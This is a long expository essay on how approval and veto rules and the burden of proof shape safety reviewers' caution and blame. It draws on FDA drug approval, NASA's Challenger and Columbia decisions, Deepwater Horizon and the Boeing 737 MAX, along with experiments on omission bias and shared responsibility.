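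Off-label prescriptions, which are for uses the FDA has not approved, are a better test of whether the agency treats acts and omissions differently. In one American survey, doctors made about 150 million off-label prescriptions or renewals in 2001, and 73 percent had little or no scientific support. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the FDA mostly tolerates off-label prescribing. That would be odd if the agency were cautious about every risk, but it makes sense if officials mainly fear harm from uses they approved themselves. The agency also has little legal power over how doctors prescribe, which may be enough to explain its tolerance.

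Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that an uncertain drug can be better than a well-understood one with the same expected results, because doctors can learn from using it. Suppose a patient needs treatment twice. The familiar drug works half the time, so using it twice gives one success on average. The new drug's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every rate equally likely. The patient tries the new drug once, keeps it if it works and otherwise switches to the familiar drug. If the new drug works the first time, its chance of working again is two thirds, so this plan gives about 1.08 successes on average.

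A reviewer who fears blame would be reluctant to let doctors try new drugs, because some will fail in public even though trying them was the right decision. The argument for allowing it depends on doctors noticing failure quickly and being able to change course, which they could not do with thalidomide.

### Deaths, important drugs and different diseases

Some critics claim that the FDA causes more deaths than it prevents. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) bases this claim on comparisons before and after 1962, between countries, and between approved and off-label uses. For the effects of the 1962 amendments, it cites Peltzman first. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) had described his estimate of $300 million to $400 million a year as the cost of preventable sickness and death. But in Peltzman's 1973 paper, that figure is the value consumers would have got from the missing drugs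 beyond their price, not a count of deaths.

To count deaths from delay, a researcher needs to know how many patients would have taken a drug, how much better it was than existing treatments, and how many people would have died from bad drugs that a looser system let through. Wardell's estimate of deaths from the late arrival of a beta-blocker covers only a drug that turned out to work, so it can't show on its own whether the FDA was too cautious overall.

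The average delay also overstates the wait for the best drugs. In 1994, David Dranove and David Meltzer found that more important drugs got through development and approval faster. Multiplying the average delay by the benefits of the most valuable drugs therefore exaggerates the harm. Their finding also counts somewhat against a simple version of the blame argument, because a reviewer who cared only about not approving a harmful drug would have no reason to hurry an important one. But much of the speed may have come from the companies.

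Whether the FDA is too cautious may depend on the disease. Under the usual statistical standard, a drug that doesn't work has a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial by luck. A stricter standard lets fewer useless drugs through but requires larger trials or causes more good drugs to fail. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the error rate that would harm patients least for each of a range of serious diseases. They found that the usual standard was too loose for some less deadly diseases but much too strict for deadly ones without good treatments, because patients with little to lose gain more from a chance of an effective drug.

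*Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper on more recent FDA decisions, estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits.

The FDA treats some diseases differently. It sped up reviews of AIDS drugs in 1988 after protests, and in 2013 it proposed a looser test of effectiveness for Alzheimer's drugs. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat's calculation evaluates the usual standard, not how reviewers use their discretion, and it relies on estimates of how bad each disease is. But a general fear of blame for harmful releases should make the agency too strict for every disease. Being too strict for some and too lenient for others looks more like the result of applying one conventional number to very different illnesses.

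## 1986 to 2020: Reviewers employed by the organisation they review

Unlike FDA drug reviewers, the engineers who check a rocket or an aircraft often work for the organisation that builds or flies it, and they may report to managers who want it to fly. Official inquiries have examined how reviewers employed this way behaved before the loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010, and the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.

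### Challenger

NASA formally launched shuttles under an approval rule, but shortly before launch it in effect became a veto rule. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly, and managers at three higher levels then reviewed the certification in turn. The last of these reviews took place about two weeks before launch. In the final 48 hours, a Mission Management Team asked its members to report any new problem. By then everyone had already approved the launch, so it would go ahead unless somebody objected.

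Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on further launches because of this damage, then waived it for six flights in a row. The launch director and the two top levels of shuttle management did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Thiokol's certificate for Challenger did not mention the O-rings.

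On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a launch temperature of about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers had no data from flights below 53°F, and on the flight at that temperature a lot of hot gas had leaked past the booster seals. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran its booster programme, said he could not recommend a launch either.

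Marshall's managers disputed the evidence. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, argued that cold rubber was harder and would take longer to seal the joint. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" at the recommendation. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch and that NASA might have to wait until April, though perhaps only the people in the room with him heard this. But Hardy also said he would not recommend a launch if Thiokol was against it, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by sticking to its advice.

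Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot from earlier flights. Boisjoly recalled that none of the engineers spoke in favour of launching. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody answered. Challenger broke apart soon after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

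Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that its rockets were ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice the change until days afterwards. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that any such proof would have been wrong, because five seals had survived.

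The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. Suppose the engineers' data suggest a 30 percent chance that the seal will fail. On the same evidence, the launch won't happen if it requires proof of safety, but it will go ahead if a delay requires proof of danger. Having to prove danger also makes it riskier for the engineers to object, because they may use an argument they can't support to delay a flight that would have gone well.

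The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had made much difference to him. He said the managers had given weight to tests in which O-rings still sealed after technicians cut large pieces out of them. NASA officials told the commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. The data about the seal were thin, but under NASA's usual procedure that would have been a reason to wait.

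One man at Thiokol did fear blame for a harmful release. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay while his colleagues were off the line. He told the NASA managers that if something went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had told them to fly the rocket outside the conditions it was qualified for. He tried again after the teleconference and was told it was not his concern. Kilminster signed the recommendation. As with the insulin application at the FDA, one person's fear of blame could not stop the release when someone else could sign.

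The officials with the final say never heard about the argument. Around 11:30 that night Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the risk of losing the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He had to discuss the weather because it was outside a written limit. He did not mention the O-rings. No written limit covered their temperature, and he considered the matter settled at his own level. Aldrich and three other senior officials later said they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if the written limit had been 53°F.

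The next morning Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was also worried, because thick ice on the launch tower might hit the shuttle. The head of its shuttle division told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew that Rockwell thought it was unsafe to launch. One of them told the Mission Management Team that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly." NASA's officials did not take this as an objection, and a Rockwell vice president conceded that he had never said "no-go." If the launch had still needed Rockwell's approval, this answer would have stopped it. The commission called Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but added that NASA seemed to be asking a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe. The ice did not contribute to the accident.

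The commission put most of the blame for the decision on managers at Marshall and Thiokol. In the words of *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission concluded that the managers "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The inquiry reflected well on the engineers who had objected.

### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its left wing. The shuttle stayed in orbit for 16 days. Unless somebody intervened, nobody would inspect the wing and the shuttle would return on the normal path.

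Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a team to assess the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes their work day by day. Their software, Crater, had been tested on objects of up to 3 cubic inches, but the foam measured about 1,200. Crater predicted damage deeper than the shuttle's protective tiles. The engineers thought this was an overestimate, but they could not be sure without knowing where the foam had struck, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing.

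Requests for images reached managers by three routes, and two managers contacted the Defense Department. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, phoned several colleagues to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures, and none did. She did not ask the engineers who were analysing the damage, and NASA cancelled its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

A contractor's manager told one of the team's two leaders that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need." When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed images to assess the damage, but had to show that the damage was serious before it could get them. The board found that managers had required engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required them to show that it was safe. The Thiokol engineers had faced the same demand,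 but the evidence they lacked did not exist on the night of the teleconference. The Columbia engineers knew how to get the evidence they needed, and the managers demanding it could have approved the request for images.

Rodney Rocha, the team's other leader, wrote an e-mail that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned the NASA posters that told staff to speak up about anything unsafe. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but didn't send it, because he didn't want to bypass the chain of command. The next day an official in mission operations offered to pursue the images. He declined, thinking the managers had made up their minds. The team considered including its wish for images on a slide in its final briefing but decided against it. Members told investigators that people who raised contrary views about safety risked ridicule from peers and managers.

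NASA also had a separate safety organisation. When a colleague asked its head about images, the head said he would defer to shuttle management. Safety staff attended both the engineers' and the managers' meetings but, in the board's judgment, accepted the analysis without challenging it.

The managers had reasons to hope that the foam was harmless. NASA had promised to launch an important section of the space station by 19 February 2004 and had given its staff a screensaver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the schedule had no slack left. Foam had also struck a booster in October, and managers had cleared the next flight anyway. Anyone who called foam dangerous would contradict a decision that many of the managers had taken part in. Ham had a leading role in preparing the upcoming launch, which NASA would have had to postpone if the reasons for accepting foam strikes proved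 wrong.

Deference explains only part of what happened. On 24 January the engineers reported that their analysis did not show a danger to the flight. They stressed how uncertain the analysis was, but Ham's team heard only an oral summary, without their charts. Ham also believed that nobody could repair the wing even if the images showed damage. A manager who believed this might refuse the images without thinking about blame. Nobody knows whether images would have saved the crew, as Furniss noted in his report on the board chairman's testimony. But no one at NASA or its contractors tried to find out how good the images would be or what they would cost, so the managers turned down the request knowing very little about it.

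The wing burned through during re-entry on 1 February and the crew died. Steven Wallace, a member of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, told Aerospace America that Ham and other managers had "really suppressed open communications." Ham, close to tears at a press conference, said that everyone had been trying to do the right thing. The board warned against assuming that replacing a few people would solve NASA's problems, because organisations shape people's choices in ways they may not realise. It traced both shuttle accidents to the failure of the same organisational system.

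### Deepwater Horizon

The drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded on 20 April 2010 while drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Anyone on the rig could stop a job they thought unsafe. This power, known as stop-work authority, is a veto rule in which everyone is a reviewer. The crew saw several warnings that day, but nobody stopped the job.

The government investigators reported in September 2011 that the crew's failure to stop work "after encountering multiple hazards and warnings" was a contributing cause of the blowout, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Unmanaged Risk in the Gulf* (2011). They also found that BP had not formally assessed the risks of its main decisions in the days before the blowout, and had failed to document and communicate personnel changes. A worker on the rig would therefore have had to judge from scattered signs whether the well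 was dangerous. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* similarly reports that BP, Halliburton and Transocean, the three main companies on the project, had saved time and money through decisions whose risks officials did not fully appreciate.

These findings suggest that the crew kept working more because they misread the danger than because they were afraid to speak up. Eleven people died on the rig, and a worker who expected an explosion would have had a much stronger reason to stop the job than any manager could give for continuing. Pressure may still have mattered earlier, when the signs were milder and stopping would have meant an expensive and possibly unnecessary delay. Everyone on a rig can see the delay when work stops, but no one can be sure that stopping prevented a disaster.

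The case is also evidence against the assumption that silence brings little blame under a veto rule. Because the companies had given every worker the power to stop the job, any worker could be blamed for not using it. In its *Macondo Investigation Report Volume 4* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board examined how stop-work authority affects workers' liability under the offshore safety rules that followed the disaster. It judged the rules' provisions for worker participation insufficient, partly because they did not provide for safety representatives elected by the workers. An elected representative would be better placed to object, because raising doubts would be part of the job and management would not have chosen who held it.

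Coles (2011), in *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses*, wrote that the 2011 government report gave BP "the lion's share" of the blame. But people inside the company could not have relied on that in advance. Each of them had less reason to stop the job if they expected BP to take the blame as an organisation, and more reason if they expected investigators to look at the crew's silence.

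### Boeing's authorised representatives

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees, known as authorised representatives, confirm on its behalf that new designs meet its safety rules. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls the practice nearly universal among manufacturers. A representative can hold up a design by not signing, so these employees have approval power over the work of the company that pays them.

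Two crashes of the 737 MAX within five months killed 346 people, and both involved MCAS, an automatic system Boeing had added to the plane. The US House transportation committee investigated and, according to AirInsight's summary of its findings, documented several instances in which authorised representatives failed to tell the FAA important information that could have made the plane safer. In some instances a representative had raised concerns inside Boeing. Because the approval rule covered only the representative's signature, the FAA would see an approved design and no sign of a dispute if a representative told only Boeing about a problem and the work went ahead.

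In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on members of the unit that did this work. Lawmakers learned of the letters from a report by the Transportation Department's inspector general and cited them when they asked the FAA for survey data, according to Claims Journal (2020). A letter of investigation is not a finding of guilt, and the FAA sent both after the 737 MAX was grounded in March 2019. But the lawmakers also wrote that problems with this system of delegation had "played key contributing roles" in the crashes.

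The earlier worked example shows how an approval power can fail in this way. In it, a reviewer under an approval rule expected 9 units of blame for a harmful release and 1 for a wrongful delay. If the reviewer works for the company that wants the release, a delay may bring much more than 1 unit. At 6 units, the release threshold rises from 10 percent to 6 / (9 + 6), or 40 percent, the same as under the veto rule in that example. A reviewer who signs is still responsible for a disaster, but the disaster is unlikely and distant, while the pressure from a manager who wants the work finished is immediate.

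Boeing did not employ the FAA's own specialists, and some of them did object, but their managers overruled them "at the behest of Boeing," according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). FDA leaders have sometimes overruled their reviewers too. An override can be the right decision, since specialists make mistakes. But a specialist who has seen managers side with the company several times has less reason to spend months on the next objection.

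In its final report, the House Transportation Committee blamed Boeing's engineers for faulty assumptions, Boeing's management for a lack of transparency and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight." The majority party's staff wrote the report, according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), so it has less authority than a bipartisan inquiry would.

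### Comparing the four cases

| Case | What silence did | Who had to prove what | Who got the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | After certification, the launch went ahead | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the seals would fail | Managers at Marshall and Thiokol |
| Columbia | The shuttle returned without an inspection of the wing | Engineers had to prove the damage was dangerous before they could get images of it | Shuttle managers and NASA as an organisation |
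| Deepwater Horizon | The job continued | Nobody had to make a formal case that the main decisions were safe | Mostly BP, but also the crew for not stopping |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A missing signature held up a design, but doubts that stayed inside Boeing did not | Boeing had to show compliance, partly to its own employees | Boeing and the FAA |

Challenger and the 737 MAX are the most informative pair, because reviewers in both had the power of approval at some point. Thiokol's managers could have stopped the launch by repeating their initial recommendation against it, and Boeing's representatives could have withheld a signature. Both groups worked for companies that stood to lose from a delay. The approval rule alone did not make them cautious, which counts against a simple reading of the FDA evidence, that reviewers become cautious because nothing proceeds without their approval.

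Frances Kelsey had only a veto over thalidomide and held out for more than a year against a company that did not employ her. Her case also differed from Boisjoly's in other ways, so comparing the two doesn't show that the employer matters more than the rule. Kelsey could ask for more evidence every 60 days, her supervisor backed her, and the law put the burden of proof on the company. Boisjoly had one evening to make his case, and his vice president changed sides.

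The burden of proof may deserve as much attention as the default. A veto rule doesn't require the reviewer to prove danger, and Kelsey never did. An approval rule doesn't guarantee that the product's supporters must prove safety, because managers can instead demand that the reviewer prove a refusal is justified. This happened at Thiokol in a single conversation, with no change to the written rules, and Lund did not realise it until later.

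### Objections that stopped work

Managers at these organisations acted on some warnings. NASA called off the Challenger launch on 27 January, the day before the disaster, because of high crosswinds. In the summer of 2002, staff found technical problems during routine maintenance of the shuttle Discovery, and NASA grounded all its shuttles even though the schedule was already tight. The Columbia board judged that NASA had handled those problems well. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, told his boss before the second Challenger teleconference that if Thiokol persisted, NASA should not launch.

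The objections that succeeded tended to rest on something anyone could check, such as wind speed or the condition of a shuttle in a hangar. Boisjoly had to persuade managers with photographs of soot and an argument about cold rubber, and Rocha had to do it with software that nobody had tested on an object of that size. Mulloy's phone call about the parachutes fits this pattern, because he reported the smaller problem, which broke a written limit, and withheld the larger one, which did not. A written temperature limit, agreed before anyone had a launch date to protect, would have given Thiokol's engineers a rule to cite, though it would not have helped with a danger that nobody had foreseen.

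These few cases cannot show how often reviewers defer, because investigators chose them for how they ended. In a made-up example, engineers object before 100 launches, managers accept 90 of the objections and override 10, and one of those 10 flights ends in disaster. An inquiry would find that managers had overridden an engineer's warning, just as it would if they had overridden all 100. Nobody holds a public inquiry into delayed launches, whether or not the delay was justified.

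Some of the people involved made a version of this complaint. After the presidential commission on the oil spill questioned the safety culture of the whole offshore industry, the American Petroleum Institute, which represents oil companies, replied that one incident should not cast doubt on everyone. The institute had an obvious interest in saying so, but its logic is sound. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* records that Harold Gehman, the chairman of the Columbia board, said a report on all the good things NASA does would be thicker than his own.

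Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators read the engineers' charts and e-mails knowing that the seal had failed and the wing had burned through. On the night before the Challenger launch, Marshall's managers were hearing from a company that had certified the same rocket 18 days earlier and could not say how much more dangerous the cold made it. The inquiries are much better evidence of how a reviewer's objection can fail than of how often it does. Sworn testimony and e-mails from the time show that engineers found themselves having to prove danger, that people with doubts kept quiet when managers asked for objections or seemed to have decided, and that the person who signed for a company could be someone other than its most worried employee.

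## 1990 to 2022: Experiments on blame for acts, omissions and shared decisions

Since 1990, psychologists have run many experiments that give people two versions of a story differing only in whether someone acted. An inquiry after a disaster can't make this comparison, because it can't establish how much blame a silent reviewer would have received for signing an approval instead. Most of the experiments have found omission bias, with people judging the person who acted more harshly. If the bias also applies to safety reviewers, signing exposes them to blame under an approval rule and silence protects them under a veto rule. But most of the stories were about parents, tennis players and strangers dividing a dollar. The bias shrinks or disappears when the person who did nothing had a duty to act or left a record of the choice, and both are often true of reviewers.

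### The vaccine and the salad dressing

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to imagine a disease that kills 10 out of every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students had to name the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should make it compulsory. A government that wants as few deaths as possible should accept up to 9 deaths per 10,000. Only 9 percent of the students went that high, while 57 percent gave a number from 1 to 8 and 23 percent would not accept a single death from the vaccine.

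The share of students who accepted a rate of 9 rose to 47 percent when the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway. Many of the students had therefore objected to killing a child who would otherwise have lived. Raising the price of the vaccine fivefold left most answers the same.

In a second experiment, students accepted an average of about 5.5 vaccine deaths per 10,000 for their own child, and 5.8 for a law covering all children, to prevent 10 deaths from flu. They therefore treated a death from the vaccine as about 1.8 times as bad as a death from flu. This ratio corresponds to the weight w in Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model of drug approval. A student in a pilot study explained the reluctance by saying, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

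The second experiment also varied what the students knew about the risk. In one version, 100 in 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, and no available test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, but students accepted only about 4.4 deaths for their own child. When students were also told that the susceptible children had too much of a certain chemical, the figure fell to 3.2. A hidden risk group for the flu made no difference. Reviewers nearly always know of something missing from the evidence on a new drug, such as which patients will react badly. If they think as these students did, they will count that gap against the drug and pay less attention to similar gaps in what doctors know about the untreated disease.

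Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) asked about blame more directly in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* than the vaccine experiments, which were about choices. In one of their stories, a club player called John is about to play the tennis champion Ivan Lendl in a final and knows Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one version, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Lendl orders the dressing himself and John says nothing. Of 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police or keeps quiet while they fine an innocent driver. This time 39 students rated silence as less immoral and none rated it as more immoral. When the students imagined sitting on a jury, 34 would have made John pay more for recommending the dressing than for staying silent.

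People might judge John's silence more kindly because they think he wanted the result less. The researchers tested this with a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it. Of the 33 students who saw no difference in John's intentions, 10 still judged the recommendation worse, and none judged the silence worse. The share who judged the recommendation worse was much smaller than before, though the questions also differed in other ways. Most of those who excused John's silence in the first experiment said he had played a smaller part in causing the stomach ache.

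In another of their experiments, 48 students considered an infection with a 20 percent chance of causing permanent brain damage. A treatment would remove that risk but had a 15 percent chance of causing the same damage. The students rated treating and doing nothing as a physician, as the patient and as a public health official, then again with the two risks reversed. Across the cases, they rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. But they preferred doing nothing when it was more dangerous in only 19 of 144 comparisons, or 13 percent. One student granted that treatment was slightly safer but added that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."

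Few people will knowingly choose a worse outcome just to avoid acting, so a reviewer's own omission bias may not matter much. But about two thirds of the students judged another person more harshly for acting, and a reviewer who expects such judgments may become cautious even without agreeing with them.

In all of these stories, nothing changes unless someone acts, as under an approval rule. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, wrote stories in which a change happens unless someone prevents it, as a release does under a veto rule. People still preferred to do nothing, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes caused by an act, even when the act had kept things as they were. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that switching the default also switches which outcome the bias favors.

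Baron and Ritov (1994), in *Reference points and omission bias*, found a preference for leaving things as they are, separate from omission bias. Under an approval rule, both tendencies favor keeping the product off the market. Under a veto rule they conflict, because doing nothing lets a new product out. These tendencies alone would therefore make reviewers err further toward caution under an approval rule than toward permissiveness under a veto rule.

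### Challenges and replications

Students' answers about imaginary children might not predict real decisions. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Of the 103 who replied, 43 had refused the vaccine for their children or said they would. These parents were more likely than the others to think the vaccine more dangerous than the disease and to show omission bias on test questions. The difference in omission bias remained when the researchers compared parents with the same beliefs about the danger (p = 0.004). Readers of such a magazine were not typical parents, and some may have adopted the reasoning to justify a decision they had already made.

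American courts treated vaccine makers similarly. The whooping cough vaccine caused serious neurological injury in about one in 310,000 doses, far less harm than the disease had once done. By 1987 its only American manufacturer was setting aside 70 percent of the price to cover lawsuits, according to Ritov and Baron. The oral polio vaccine occasionally caused polio, and its maker had to pay for such cases. Nobody had sued the maker of the injected vaccine, which was less safe overall because it sometimes failed to prevent the disease. A company could also be liable for a vaccine it sold, but not for one it decided not to produce.

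Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed both that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate and that such reluctance would be a bias. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of the vaccine and the disease were balanced, and a clear majority in both groups chose the vaccine. Their further experiments found flaws in earlier measures that could make most people look opposed to vaccination when they were not. They concluded that people choose the option they expect to regret less if it goes badly, which led some to vaccinate and others to refuse.

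The criticism of the measures is sound. On a scale from 0 to 10 where the right answer is 9, nearly all careless answers will look like omission bias. Open questions have a different problem. When Ritov and Baron let 40 students write any number, the average answer was that the flu would have to kill more than 2,584 children in 100,000 before they would accept a vaccine that killed 10. A few enormous answers could have produced that average.

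The regret explanation weakens the argument about reviewers less. A reviewer who approves a drug because refusing it would be harder to live with has no omission bias, but may still think mostly about avoiding blame. However, regret can push reviewers toward approval or refusal, depending on the circumstances, and the direction may have changed when AIDS patients protested against the FDA.

In their reply, *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, Baron and Ritov (2004) reported new data that showed omission bias with methods they considered appropriate. They accepted that people vary a great deal and that some have the opposite bias, toward action, but argued that omission bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority have it. They also revised the explanation, arguing that people mostly object to causing harm directly rather than to acting as such.

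This revision weakens the case for applying the experiments to reviewers. A parent who has a child vaccinated is close to the harm, but after an FDA official approves a drug, a company still has to sell it, a doctor has to prescribe it and a patient has to take it. If directness is what matters, the official may receive much less extra blame for approving a harmful drug than the vaccine experiments suggest.

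The result for blame has held up better than the result for choices. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the stories about John and the witness with 313 Americans online, after publishing their analysis plan. In the original experiment, each student had compared all the versions side by side, which critics suspected of producing the effect. This time, each participant read only one version of each story. Participants still judged the act worse than the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the other, and awarded the victim more compensation when the harm came from an act. Contrary to what the researchers expected, participants thought the person who stayed silent would feel more regret than the one who acted.

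DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, tested twelve offences, including violence, theft and disloyalty, and found the effect in all of them.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, combined 49 results from 21 samples in 13 articles. On average, people judged the act more harshly than the omission, or chose against it, by 0.45 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the act will be harsher than a randomly chosen rating of the omission about 62 percent of the time, or 54 to 71 percent across the confidence interval. The effect was stronger for blame and moral judgment than for decisions.

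There were some signs that journals favored positive results, though the effect survived most corrections for this. Its size also depends on the statistical model. An earlier summary of the same project, Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, gave 0.80 for 21 samples. The tendency to blame people more for acts is therefore well established, but any precise number for it in a formula would be a guess.

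### People who have a duty to speak

Nobody had given John the job of protecting Lendl's health, and one student excused him by saying that it was not his responsibility to warn Lendl. A safety reviewer can't use this excuse for a dangerous product, because protecting people from it is the reviewer's job.

Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, tested whether the relationship between two people changes how others judge harmful acts and omissions. In three experiments, participants read about someone who either lied to another person or deliberately withheld the truth. The two could be friends or strangers, and the wrongdoer could be the other's superior or equal. Participants still judged the act worse than the omission, but the gap was larger when the wrongdoer had little responsibility for the victim. When the wrongdoer had a lot of responsibility,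 participants seemed to look more at the outcome and less at how it came about. Rank can also raise blame overall. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) report that Haidt and Baron's participants blamed a superior much more than an employee for the same harmful act.

This suggests that silence will protect a reviewer less than it protected John. People in responsible positions may still favour omissions in their own choices, though. Ritov and Baron mention an earlier study of theirs in which people who imagined themselves in a position of responsibility had the opposite bias. But in the brain damage experiment, the students' preference for doing nothing was 23 points when they answered as a public health official and 11 when they answered as a physician. The difference between the roles was not statistically significant, and the students were imagining jobs they had never held. Yeung and colleagues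 found some indication that responsibility matters, but had too few studies to be sure.

### Silence that leaves a record

Omissions may also attract less blame because they are hard to prove. Someone who fails to help can say that they didn't notice or have time. DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission effect in moral cognition*, tested this with stories in which a person could save a victim but decided not to. In some versions, the person pressed an opt-out button that had no effect on the victim but proved that the person had made a choice. Participants judged someone who pressed it as harshly as someone who had directly caused the death.

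A "no objection" signature under a veto rule is much like this button, because the release would go ahead without it. But a reviewer who signs can't later claim that they never got to the file.

People also seem to know that doing nothing protects them from blame, and to use this. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, ran an online game with 225 people. One player, the owner, received a dollar, and another, the taker, had 15 seconds to choose between taking 10 cents and taking 90 cents of it. If the taker let the time run out, the computer gave the taker 85 cents and left the owner with nothing, which was worse for both of them than the 90-cent choice. In some games, a third player could then take up to 30 cents from the taker at no cost.

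The threat of punishment raised the share of takers who let the clock run out from 28 to 51 percent. In a second experiment, which added an even split as an option, it raised the share from 21 to 49 percent. The researchers also ran follow-up games with new players, in which the taker could get the 85-cent result only by choosing it.

| How the taker got the money | Taker and owner received | Average punishment, first experiment | Average punishment, second experiment |
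|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to take 90 cents | 90¢ and 10¢ | 20.8¢ | 24.1¢ |
| Let the clock run out | 85¢ and 0¢ | 14.4¢ | 16.2¢ |
| Chose the same result openly (follow-up games) | 85¢ and 0¢ | 29.9¢ | 27.4¢ |

In the first experiment, takers who let the clock run out were punished about half as much as those who openly chose the same result. In the second, they were punished about 60 percent as much. The new players punished the 90-cent choice about as much as the original ones had, so comparing the two groups is reasonable. These results give some support to the assumption in the worked example at the start that silence halves the blame for a harmful release, although the sums were tiny and the takers acted deliberately.

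The rise in omissions is slightly weaker evidence that people let the clock run out on purpose, because some may have been too slow. Takers saw the exact amounts only when the clock started, and those who also had to think about punishment had more to consider in the 15 seconds. An overworked reviewer with a veto can also be too slow, and an outsider would find it just as hard to tell which silences were deliberate.

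The protection also depended on who was judging. The third players thought letting the clock run out was less wrong than taking 90 cents, but the owners rated the two about equally wrong. Patients hurt by a drug may likewise care little whether the reviewer signed anything, while investigators and newspaper readers, who lost nothing themselves, are more likely to care.

### Delegated and shared decisions

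Blame for a release can also fall on the managers who wanted it. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) let players choose a fair division of money, choose an unfair one or hand the choice to someone else. Other players could then punish them, and these punishments measured whom they held responsible. Handing over the choice shifted much of the responsibility, and this was a strong motive for doing so.

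Managers who give a safety committee the final say can gain in the same way. If the committee approves a product that turns out to be dangerous, they can point out that the experts agreed. The committee would therefore expect more blame for a harmful release and become more cautious. Managers who only invite objections keep the decision and more of the blame. This is a second reason, separate from omission bias, to expect more caution under an approval rule. It applies only as far as outsiders believe the committee was free to say no, which they might doubt if its members were company employees, like Boeing's representatives.

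Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson (2015), in *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, studied groups in which one member proposed how to divide some money and the members then voted, some with more votes than others. The recipients could punish each member separately, and they mainly punished the proposer and the member with the most votes. There was only weak evidence that they also punished members who could have vetoed the proposal. In an online experiment, people said the proposer had the most influence over the result.

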